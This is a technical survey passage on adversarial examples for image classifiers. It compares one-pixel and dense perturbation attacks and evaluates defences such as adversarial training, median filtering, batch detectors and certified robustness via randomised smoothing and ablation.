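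Images are typically a short distance from the decision boundary. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found that the smallest perturbation that changed the prediction of an ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 had an average l2 norm of 0.38, or an average l-infinity norm of 0.013 (about 3/255). They took the gradients from separately trained copies of the network, so the nearest point on the boundary may be closer.

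Suppose the boundary is flat and at an l2 distance of 0.38 from the image. If all the gradient's entries are equally large, a one-pixel change would need an l2 norm of about 12 to reach the boundary, which is 32 times that distance. The largest possible one-pixel change has a norm of 1.73, so it could cross the boundary only if the pixel accounted for at least 4.8% of the gradient's squared length, compared with an equal share of 0.1%. One-pixel attacks should therefore succeed mainly when the image is unusually close to the boundary, when its sensitivity is unusually concentrated, or when the boundary curves towards it.

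This fits the much higher success rates on the blurred and clipped Kaggle images. Su and colleagues also use the boundary's position to explain why changing one pixel often turns a ship into an airplane but rarely the reverse. If a class occupies a long, thin region, its images lie near the edge and are easy to push out, while images from other classes are hard to push in.

*Exploring Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that even a network with perfect accuracy on a toy task was vulnerable to one-pixel changes. These vulnerabilities lay close to the decision boundary, and the loss of the information that the altered pixel covered up could not explain them.

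Without a limit on colour, changing almost any single pixel would be enough to alter the prediction. A flat decision boundary can be crossed by changing one input far enough, unless that input has a weight of exactly zero. This fits Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's results with colours far outside the valid range. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) gives a more general geometric argument that adversarial examples with few altered inputs are a natural by-product of dividing a high-dimensional space into a limited number of labelled regions.

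For dense changes, the boundary is close in many directions at once. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured this around 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images:

1. Find the shortest perturbation, by l2 norm, that changes the prediction.
2. Find the next shortest one at right angles to it.
3. Continue until there are 50 perturbations, all at right angles to one another.
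4. Choose 100 random mixtures of these directions and measure how far away the boundary is along each.

As Paiton and colleagues added directions, the distance to the decision boundary grew slowly, with most of the growth coming from the first few. Between the chosen directions, the boundary was usually only somewhat farther away. For the ordinary network, people would not readily notice even the fiftieth perturbation. Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples fill large connected regions, not the isolated pockets that researchers had suggested in 2013. They left out boundary points with impossible colour values, which for the ordinary network could occur in more than half of the sampled directions.

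Large regions of this kind help explain why FGSM works with only a rough estimate of the best direction, and why a random start hardly affects PGD. They do little to explain one-pixel attacks, because a mixture of 50 dense perturbations will almost never add up to a change in a single pixel. Paiton and colleagues didn't measure the distance in single-pixel directions.

Tanay and Griffin's explanation may apply to both kinds of attack. As *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* summarises it, the decision boundary tilts so that it lies close to the images in directions along which natural images vary little. Training does little to correct the boundary in those directions, because few training images differ from one another along them. FGSM's fine-grained pattern and a single bright dot are both rare in photographs, so a badly placed boundary could make the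 network vulnerable to either. Nobody seems to have tested this directly for single pixels.

### Patterns that people don't use

A very different account attributes adversarial examples to the training data. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that images contain non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. A feature is useful if it correlates with the true label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst perturbation within the budget. Standard training rewards any useful feature, including those that people can't see or don't rely on.

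Their main experiment trains a network on images that all appear to have the wrong label. Crawford and colleagues repeated it on CIFAR-10:

1. Use targeted PGD to turn each training image into an adversarial example for a randomly chosen class.
2. Label the altered image with that class. A slightly altered dog might now have the label "ship".
3. Train a new network on these images and labels only.
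4. Test it on ordinary, unaltered images with their true labels.

The new network classified 62.0% of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It could not have learned this from the visible contents of the training images, which had no connection with the random labels, so it must have learned from what PGD had added. In a harder version, images of each class were always labeled as the next class, so learning from the visible contents would lead to wrong answers. The new network still classified 33.4% of the test images correctly.

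*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the same procedure to medical images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies test images, unaltered by an attacker, on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and argues that non-robust features mislead the standard networks there. It also cites 2023 research arguing that these features are useful only in supervised training, where every image has a label.

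The relabelling experiment shows that many adversarial perturbations contain useful patterns, but not that all of them do. Crawford and colleagues use the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit a quirk of one trained network. To find these examples, they trained four more networks in the same way from different random starting points and measured how much each adversarial example changed the four networks' average output. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means a change as large as the usual difference in output between clean images of the two classes.

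| Epsilon | Accuracy under targeted PGD | Successful examples scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Most of the successful examples at a budget of 1/255 hardly affected the other networks, but almost all of those at the usual budget of 8/255 fooled them too. Researchers who tested only 8/255 would conclude that non-robust features explain nearly all successful examples, while those who tested only 1/255 would find mostly quirks of the attacked network.

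Two further tests support the distinction. Crawford and colleagues made adversarial examples that deliberately left the other networks' predictions unchanged, and trained a new network on them with the random target labels. Its accuracy on clean images was 11.3%, hardly better than guessing. Small random crops, rotations and colour changes returned 85.7% of these examples to their original class, compared with 4.5% of ordinary PGD examples.

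The weak point is the assumption that any example affecting several networks contains a useful feature of the data. The four extra networks had the same design and training method as the target, so they might share its quirks. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that the two types probably form a continuum.

They didn't test sparse attacks. Sparse examples transferred less well in Kotyan and Vargas's tests, which might mean that more of them exploit quirks of one network. Applying the same score to one-pixel examples would test this more directly. The relabelling experiment would also show whether a new network can learn anything about real images from single recoloured pixels.

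### Causes inside the network and in training

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes that adversarial examples are caused by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so each unit helps represent several features. A change that affects one feature then interferes with others, and an attacker could combine many small interferences into a large error. This would be another form of accumulation, but over internal features instead of pixels. In principle, changing a single pixel could also cause this accumulation, though the proposal concerns adversarial examples in general.

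The evidence linking superposition to robustness is strongest for toy models, where changing either one changed the other. For ResNet18, the only finding is that adversarial training alters superposition, which leaves open whether reducing superposition would make a network of that size more robust.

Barati and colleagues' explanation is that, as a classifier learns, its overall error rate can approach zero while its error remains high at a few points. They illustrate this with curves fitted to two training points, one from each class. One family of curves moves smoothly from the first class to the second. Another, built from Chebyshev polynomials, also classifies both points correctly but swings back and forth between them, so the prediction changes several times. Adding evenly spaced training points didn't reliably remove the swings, but placing the points at particular unevenly spaced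 positions did.

In this account, adversarial examples are inputs where the training data didn't sufficiently constrain the classifier, whatever norm the attacker uses. The account is therefore compatible with both dense and one-pixel attacks, but it doesn't predict which images will be vulnerable to which attack. Barati and colleagues also concede that it can't explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks of different designs.

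## Does a defence against one kind protect against the other?

Adversarial training, the most successful defence so far, trains a network on adversarial examples of one chosen kind. It doesn't identify a flaw whose repair would stop both dense and sparse attacks, so its protection against kinds it wasn't trained on has to be tested.

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that give a low average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues replace the loss on each image with the highest loss that an attacker can cause within the budget:

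min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of allowed perturbations and E is the average over images. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the defender's. In practice, training alternates between them:

1. Attack the current network to find a perturbation for each image in a small batch.
2. Compute the loss on the altered images, using their original labels.
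3. Adjust the parameters to lower that loss.
4. Take the next batch and attack again, because the network has changed.

If step 1 always found the true maximum, a low enough loss would guarantee that no perturbation in S could fool the network on those images. PGD finds only a good local maximum, so the guarantee depends on the conjecture that gradient attacks can't find a much higher one. Even with the true maximum, the guarantee would cover only the perturbations in S.

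In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on both clean images and their FGSM versions, minimising the average of the two losses. On MNIST with an epsilon of 0.25, this cut a maxout network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the network still misclassified one of these examples, its average confidence was 81.4%.

Training on random noise of the same size gave almost no protection. A network trained with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel had an error rate of 86.2% on FGSM examples, and one trained with smaller random changes had 90.4%. Training on changes in the harmful direction worked better because random changes mostly cancel out. Adversarial training also improved accuracy on clean digits, lowering a large maxout network's error rate from 1.14% to an average of 0.78%.

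The 17.9% measures resistance to the attack used in training. An attack with more steps would probably have found more errors, which is why Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD. In 2017, their MNIST network was more than 89% accurate against the strongest attacks they tried, with an l-infinity budget of 0.3. Their CIFAR-10 network was 46% accurate with a budget of 8/255. Against attackers without access to the network, accuracy was more than 95% on MNIST and 64% on CIFAR-10. They also found that a network needs to be much larger to resist strong attacks than to classify clean images.

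Seven PGD steps make each training update take about eight times as much computation as usual. Training with a single step takes less computation but can collapse into catastrophic overfitting, where the network learns to resist the single-step attack but PGD still defeats it. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a single-step method that collapsed in about half its runs. With an added safeguard, none of four runs collapsed, and a ResNet-18 kept 50.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Only a multi-step method that used several times as much computation did better in the same comparison.

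### The best figures so far

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, tests its entries with AutoAttack. In its 2020 table for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an ordinary network had 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, and the best network had 91.10% and 65.87%. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists the later leaders:

| Images | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
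| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | l-infinity, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

CIFAR-100 has images like those in CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The newest entries are from 2024, so unsubmitted networks could be better.

The robust networks were still less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, by an average of 7.59 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.52 points on ImageNet. Many of the CIFAR-10 comparisons are approximate because no clean accuracy was available for the exact design.

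All four leaders in the table use MeanSparse, a step added after adversarial training that suppresses small variations in a network's internal features. Such a step might make the attacker's gradients less useful without removing the adversarial examples. *MeanSparse* (2024) therefore includes a test with a version of PGD that avoids changing the suppressed features. This attack was stronger than ordinary 50-step PGD, but MeanSparse still made the network significantly more robust. The test used a ResNet-18, far smaller than the networks at the top of the leaderboard.

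AutoAttack is a stricter test than PGD alone. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports the accuracy of RobustBench's ImageNet networks under both attacks at 4/255, measured on 1,000 images. Eleven of the networks were 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points more accurate under 100-step PGD than under AutoAttack.

AutoAttack can fail too. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes networks in which extra layers at the front mask the gradients, even though every layer is differentiable. Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses only queries, can get round the masking. Choosing at random among several such networks defeats Square Attack as well, without making the networks truly robust.

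A simpler attack also casts doubt on some high scores. *Robust Image Classifiers Fail under Shifted Adversarial Perturbations* (Amerehi and Healy, 2025) reports that slightly transforming an FGSM perturbation before adding it to the image compromised models that had withstood AutoAttack and standard FGSM. Moving a perturbation sideways doesn't increase any of its norms. If the transformed perturbations stayed within the original budget, AutoAttack must have failed to find them, and the models' scores were too high. If they exceeded it, the result would show only that the defence doesn't extend to larger changes.

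Better training may not bring robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 close to 100%. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how robustness grows with model size and with the amount and quality of training data. They predict that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%. They estimate a similar limit for people, because some attacked images no longer show their original class.

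### What each budget covers

None of these scores measures resistance to a sparse attack. The table shows what the usual CIFAR-10 budgets allow, in levels out of 255. The l1 budget of 12 is common in research on l1 attacks.

| Budget | Largest equal change to every colour value | Largest equal change to one pixel's three colours | Pixels that can go from black to white |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 8 levels | 8 levels | 0 |
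| l2, 0.5 | 2.3 levels | 74 levels | 0 |
| l1, 12 | 1 level | 255 levels | 4 |
| 10 pixels | 0 levels | 255 levels | 10 |

The one-pixel attack changed colours by an average of 123 to 158 levels, depending on the network. Adversarial training at 8/255 changes each colour value by at most 8 levels, so it doesn't prepare a network for changes that large. Training with an l2 budget of 0.5 allows changes closer to those of the one-pixel attack, and an l1 budget of 12 includes every possible change to four pixels.

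A network might still learn something that helps against attacks outside its training budget. The opposite can also happen, as two invented linear classifiers for MNIST digits show. Each gives an image a score of 6 and changes its prediction when the score falls below zero. The first spreads its weights over all 784 pixels, while the second relies on only 20.

| Weights | Drop in score, l-infinity 0.25 | Result of the dense attack | Pixels needed for a sparse attack |
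|---|---|---|---|
| 784 weights of size 0.05 | 9.8 | Prediction changes | 121 |
| 20 weights of size 1 | 5.0 | Prediction stays the same | 7 |

The last column assumes that the attacker can change each pixel's brightness across the full range. Training against the dense attack favours the second classifier because its weights have a smaller total size, but that classifier is much easier to fool with a few pixels. Training against a sparse attack favours the first classifier because it has no large weights.

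Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that their network's weights became "significantly more localized" after FGSM training. The second classifier differs from the first in the same way. More localized weights don't prove that the network became easier to fool with a few pixels, because a deep network can respond to large changes in ways that aren't evident from its first-layer weights.

### A proof that norms can conflict

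In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), Tramèr and Boneh prove that in some classification problems, robustness under one norm rules out robustness under another. Their example has one strong feature and many weak ones. With invented numbers, it works like this:

- The true class is +1 or −1, and each is equally likely.
- The strong feature equals the true class 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise.
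- Each of 1,000 weak features averages 0.1 for class +1 and −0.1 for class −1, with random noise ten times as large as that average.

A single weak feature is almost useless, but their sum identifies the class 99.9% of the time.

An attacker with an l-infinity budget of 0.2 can move every weak feature's average from 0.1 to −0.1, or the reverse, but can't change the sign of the strong feature. An attacker with an l1 budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from −1 to +1, but this uses the whole budget, so the attacker can't also change the weak features.

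| True class | Attack | Strong feature usually indicates | Weak features indicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | l-infinity, 0.2 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | l1, 2 | +1 | −1 |

The two rows describe identical data, so no classifier can distinguish them. If it outputs +1, the l1 attack succeeds, and if it outputs −1, the l-infinity attack succeeds. The same holds with the signs reversed. An attacker who can use either norm can therefore limit any classifier to 50% accuracy. Yet a classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps 95% accuracy under the l-infinity attack, and one that uses only the weak features keeps about 99.9% under the l1 attack.

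Real images may contain features that survive both attacks, so the proof doesn't show that the conflict is unavoidable for photographs. But Tramèr and Boneh also found a conflict in practice. On MNIST, networks trained against l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks together reached only about 50% robust accuracy, which Tramèr and Boneh attribute to gradient masking. An MNIST network can resist l-infinity attacks by ignoring any pixel value below a threshold, because the digits are nearly black and white. The threshold doesn't stop an attack from turning a black pixel white, but it makes the gradient at that pixel zero, so the gradient attacks used in training may miss such a change.

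### Sparse attacks on adversarially trained networks

In the CIFAR-10 tests in *Sparse-PGD* (2024), training against dense attacks gave little protection against sparse ones. When an attacker could change 20 pixels, networks trained with an l-infinity budget of 8/255 kept almost none of their accuracy under the combined Sparse-AutoAttack. Networks trained with an l2 budget of 0.5 did only slightly better. Those trained with an l1 budget of 12 kept more, which is consistent with that budget covering every possible change to four pixels. Networks trained on examples generated by the Sparse-PGD attack were by far the most robust.

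Adversarial training against sparse attacks also needs a strong attack. Croce and Hein trained networks with PGD0 in 2019, but in later tests this gave little protection against stronger sparse attacks. PGD0 often settles on poor pixel positions, so the network learns to resist changes to the wrong pixels.

In a 2025 follow-up, *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu examined training with one attack step under a pixel budget. They found that it suffers from catastrophic overfitting, which fixes developed for other norms don't solve. They attribute the overfitting to the pixel positions chosen by the single step and to a loss that changes more abruptly under a pixel budget than under l-infinity, l2 or l1 budgets. They prevented it by smoothing the loss, partly with soft labels, which spread some of the target probability over other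 classes. Smoothing also narrowed the gap to multi-step training but didn't close it.

Much less evidence exists on how well networks trained against sparse attacks withstand PGD, because researchers mostly test them with other sparse attacks. The training objective gives no reason to expect protection. If each training example changes only 20 of 1,024 pixels, the other 1,004 stay untouched, and the network can retain thousands of small sensitivities whose effects only a dense attack would combine. The linear classifier with 784 small weights fails under a dense attack for the same reason.

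One defence that isn't based on adversarial training also seems to leave single pixels exposed. DeepDefense, by Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025), in *DeepDefense*, adds a term to the training loss that aligns the gradient at several layers with the features there. The aim is to make the loss insensitive to most small changes. Lin and colleagues compared six convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, counting only images that every network had classified correctly. The table gives the accuracy of three of them:

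| Attack | Ordinary training | PGD training | DeepDefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8.28% | 24.62% | 74.57% |
| Auto-PGD | 0.12% | 42.52% | 57.82% |
| Targeted Auto-PGD | 0% | 28.04% | 19.35% |
| AutoAttack | 86.34% | 87.53% | 86.54% |

They report that all six networks were similarly vulnerable to the one-pixel attack, and suggest that smoothing gradients may not help against attacks that don't use gradients. The suggestion is reasonable, but the evidence is one image per network, with no success rate.

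The dense results are also weaker than the first row suggests. DeepDefense's accuracy falls from 74.57% under PGD to 19.35% under targeted Auto-PGD, below the figure for PGD training, which suggests that it partly masks gradients. The last row must reflect different settings or a fault, because AutoAttack includes Auto-PGD and couldn't leave accuracy at 86% when Auto-PGD alone reduces it to 0.12%.

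### Training for several norms at once

A defender can include perturbations from several norms in the set S. Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of doing this. One attacks each image under every norm and trains on the perturbation with the highest loss, while the other trains on all the perturbations and averages their losses. Networks trained either way were less robust to each attack than networks trained on that attack alone.

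In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained networks against a version of PGD that calculates a step for each norm, takes the one that raises the loss most, and repeats. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way kept 47.0% accuracy when the attacker could choose between an l-infinity budget of 0.03, an l2 budget of 0.5 and an l1 budget of 12. Earlier methods had reached 40.6%.

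This is the closest to a defence against both kinds of attack. An l-infinity budget of 0.03 is almost 8/255, and the l1 budget allows four pixels to take any colour. If the l1 tests had found every perturbation within that budget that fools the network, the network would also be safe from the one-pixel attack on those 47% of images. But gradient-based l1 attacks can miss large changes to single pixels that a search would find, so the tests should include a sparse attack.

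The top networks on the leaderboards have mostly been built to resist attacks under one norm. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 points over ten networks from RobustBench's l-infinity leaderboard for CIFAR-10. This suggests that an l-infinity score is a poor guide to robustness against an attacker who can choose the norm, although the gap's exact size depends on the norms and budgets compared.

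### Filtering out isolated pixels

Defenders can easily remove a single pixel in a strange colour, but this defence doesn't work against dense attacks. A median filter replaces each colour value with the middle value of the nine in a 3 by 3 window around it. Suppose the nine values run from 0.40 to 0.48 in steps of 0.01, with the median, 0.44, at the centre of the window. If an attacker changes the centre to 1, the median becomes 0.45, so the filter reduces a change of 0.56 to 0.01.

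An attacker must change five of the nine values in a median filter's nine-pixel window to control its output completely. An attack that alters one pixel, or ten scattered ones, rarely does this, but an attacker who knows about the filter can group five altered pixels in one window. On an image with fine detail, even one altered pixel may noticeably change the output, because it can shift the median to the next value in sorted order, which may be very different.

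Dense changes survive a 3×3 median filter more easily than one-pixel changes do. If all nine values in the window rise by 8/255, so does the median. If some rise by that amount and others fall by it, the median moves by at most 8/255 and usually by less. The filter therefore weakens an FGSM pattern whose signs vary from pixel to pixel, but an attacker can include the filter in PGD's gradient computation and find a pattern that survives.

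The filter also blurs clean images. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, point out that such transformations distort every input, attacked or not, and so reduce accuracy on clean images. The effect should be greatest on thumbnails, where a nine-pixel window can contain an eye or a wheel.

Pixel restoration is meant to avoid this drawback by repairing only suspicious pixels. Morshed and colleagues list it among the main defences against one-pixel attacks, along with anomaly detection, image transformations and robust training, and recommend more work on recovering selected pixels. A simple version would compare each pixel with the median of its neighbours and replace it if they differed by more than 100 levels. On a plain background, that would remove a pixel changed by the one-pixel attack's average amount. It would miss most changes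 made by the five-pixel attack of 2018, which altered colours by an average of only 15 to 23 levels. Lowering the threshold to 15 levels would catch more of them but also erase real details.

How a defence performs therefore depends on whether the attacker knew about it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends focusing on adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat the particular defence, and argues that tests with other attacks are of very limited use. For example, Xu, Evans and Qi proposed feature squeezing as a detector that compares a network's predictions before and after simplifying the image, such as with a median filter. It worked well against existing attacks, including sparse ones, but in 2017 He and colleagues showed that an attacker who accounted for the detector could evade it with small perturbations. Similarly, a pixel filter that usually stops the standard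 one-pixel attack may still fail against an attacker who searches for pixels that survive the filter.

### Attacking the image again

Morimoto and colleagues propose a way to recover the original class without filtering. Most attacks stop soon after the prediction changes, so the altered image usually lies close to the decision boundary. Their method works as follows:

1. A separate detector marks the image as adversarial.
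2. The defender computes the gradient and changes the image to reduce the network's confidence in its current prediction.
3. The defender repeats step 2 until the prediction changes, and takes the new class as the original one.

The method needs no extra training and works with sound as well as images. Morimoto and colleagues report consistent results across several kinds of attack, including targeted and black-box attacks. They also report that the method has more difficulty when the image lies far from the boundary, or when a targeted attack has moved it into a class that originally had low confidence, so that the second attack leads to a third class.

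This method should often work on images made by the one-pixel attack. In attacks on clean CIFAR-10 images, the networks' average confidence in the wrong class was only 54% to 60%, so a small dense change might well restore the original prediction. An attacker who knew of the defence could try to push the image farther past the decision boundary. This is easier with PGD, which can keep raising the loss by changing the whole image, than with an attack that can change only one pixel.

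An earlier method, Attack as Defense, uses the same idea to detect adversarial images. It counts how many steps a new attack needs to change the prediction, and flags images that need only a few. Some unaltered images also lie close to the decision boundary, so the method will sometimes raise false alarms.

### Detecting a batch of altered images

A different approach looks for signs of attack in a group of images. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, compare a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones, using features from the network's last hidden layer. Their detector works in these steps:

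1. Measure how widely the features spread in each group.
2. Add a little random noise to the images and measure how the features respond.
3. Combine the differences between the groups into one number.
4. Mix the images, divide them at random into two new groups, and recalculate the number. Do this many times.
5. Raise an alarm if the original number is larger than nearly all those from the random groups.

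The cut-off in step 5 sets the rate of false alarms. The detector's power is how often it raises an alarm on batches that contain adversarial examples. An older test, which compares only the average features, had a power of 91% with 100 images but 59% with 20. For dense changes at 4/255, the new detector had a power close to 100% with only ten images.

The detector also worked against sparse attacks. When Zhou and colleagues tested it on Sparse-PGD examples with 10 to 100 altered pixels, its power was 1.000 in nearly all settings. It can therefore recognise both kinds of attack, which no filter or training method described here does as clearly. This is probably because it uses the behaviour of the network's features rather than the pattern of pixels.

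An alarm applies to a whole batch, so it doesn't identify the altered images or their true classes. A harmless change, such as a new camera, can also trigger it. In the dense tests, adversarial examples made up between 20% and 100% of a batch, and a single one among 100 clean images would be harder to detect. The sparse tests started at ten altered pixels, so they don't cover the one-pixel attack.

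Zhou and colleagues say that their detector also withstands an adaptive attack. This one result does not show that it would also stop a sparse attacker, who could choose pixels that disturb the features as little as possible.

### Two kinds of certificate

All the figures so far come from attacks that someone has tried. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation within a stated limit changes the prediction. The best-known method for the l2 norm is randomised smoothing, from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). It classifies many copies of the image with random noise added and takes the most common answer. If each colour value receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and the winning class has a probability of at least p, the prediction is safe within an l2 distance of

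R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and, after testing 100,000 noisy copies, the defender can be 99.9% confident that the network classifies at least 90% of such copies as a ship. Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28, so R is 0.64. No perturbation with an l2 norm below 0.64 can change the classification, whatever method the attacker uses. On a CIFAR-10 image, this guarantee covers changing every colour value by 2.9 levels, or changing all three colours of one pixel by 94 levels. It doesn't cover turning a black pixel white, which has a norm of 1.73.

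With noise of standard deviation σ = 1, which is as large as the whole brightness range, the winning class would need a probability of about 96% for the guarantee to cover every possible one-pixel change. Few classifiers would reach that probability under such strong noise.

Randomised ablation, from *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019), limits the number of pixels instead. It makes many copies of the image, keeps a few random pixels in each, blanks out the rest, and takes a vote. An altered pixel can affect only the copies in which it remains visible. If each copy keeps 50 of the 1,024 pixels, the share of copies that an attacker can affect is:

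| Altered pixels | Copies that show at least one of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% |
| 3 | 14.0% |
| 7 | 29.6% |
| 8 | 33.1% |

Suppose "ship" wins at least 80% of the votes. Altering seven pixels could take away at most 29.6 percentage points, leaving at least 50.4%, which is still a majority. Altering eight could leave only 46.9%. The certificate therefore covers any change to any seven pixels, even turning all seven from black to white, a change with an l2 norm of 4.6. It gives no protection against a dense attack, because changing every value by even one level affects every copy.

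Published guarantees against both kinds of attack are modest. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet predictions as correct and unchanged by any perturbation with an l2 norm below 0.5. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 4/255 gives a perturbation with an l2 norm of 6.1. Levine and Feizi certified more than half of MNIST images against changes to eight pixels, and their median certificate on ImageNet covered changes to 16 pixels.

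For a single pixel on MNIST, a defender needs neither method, because trying every possible change gives an exact answer.
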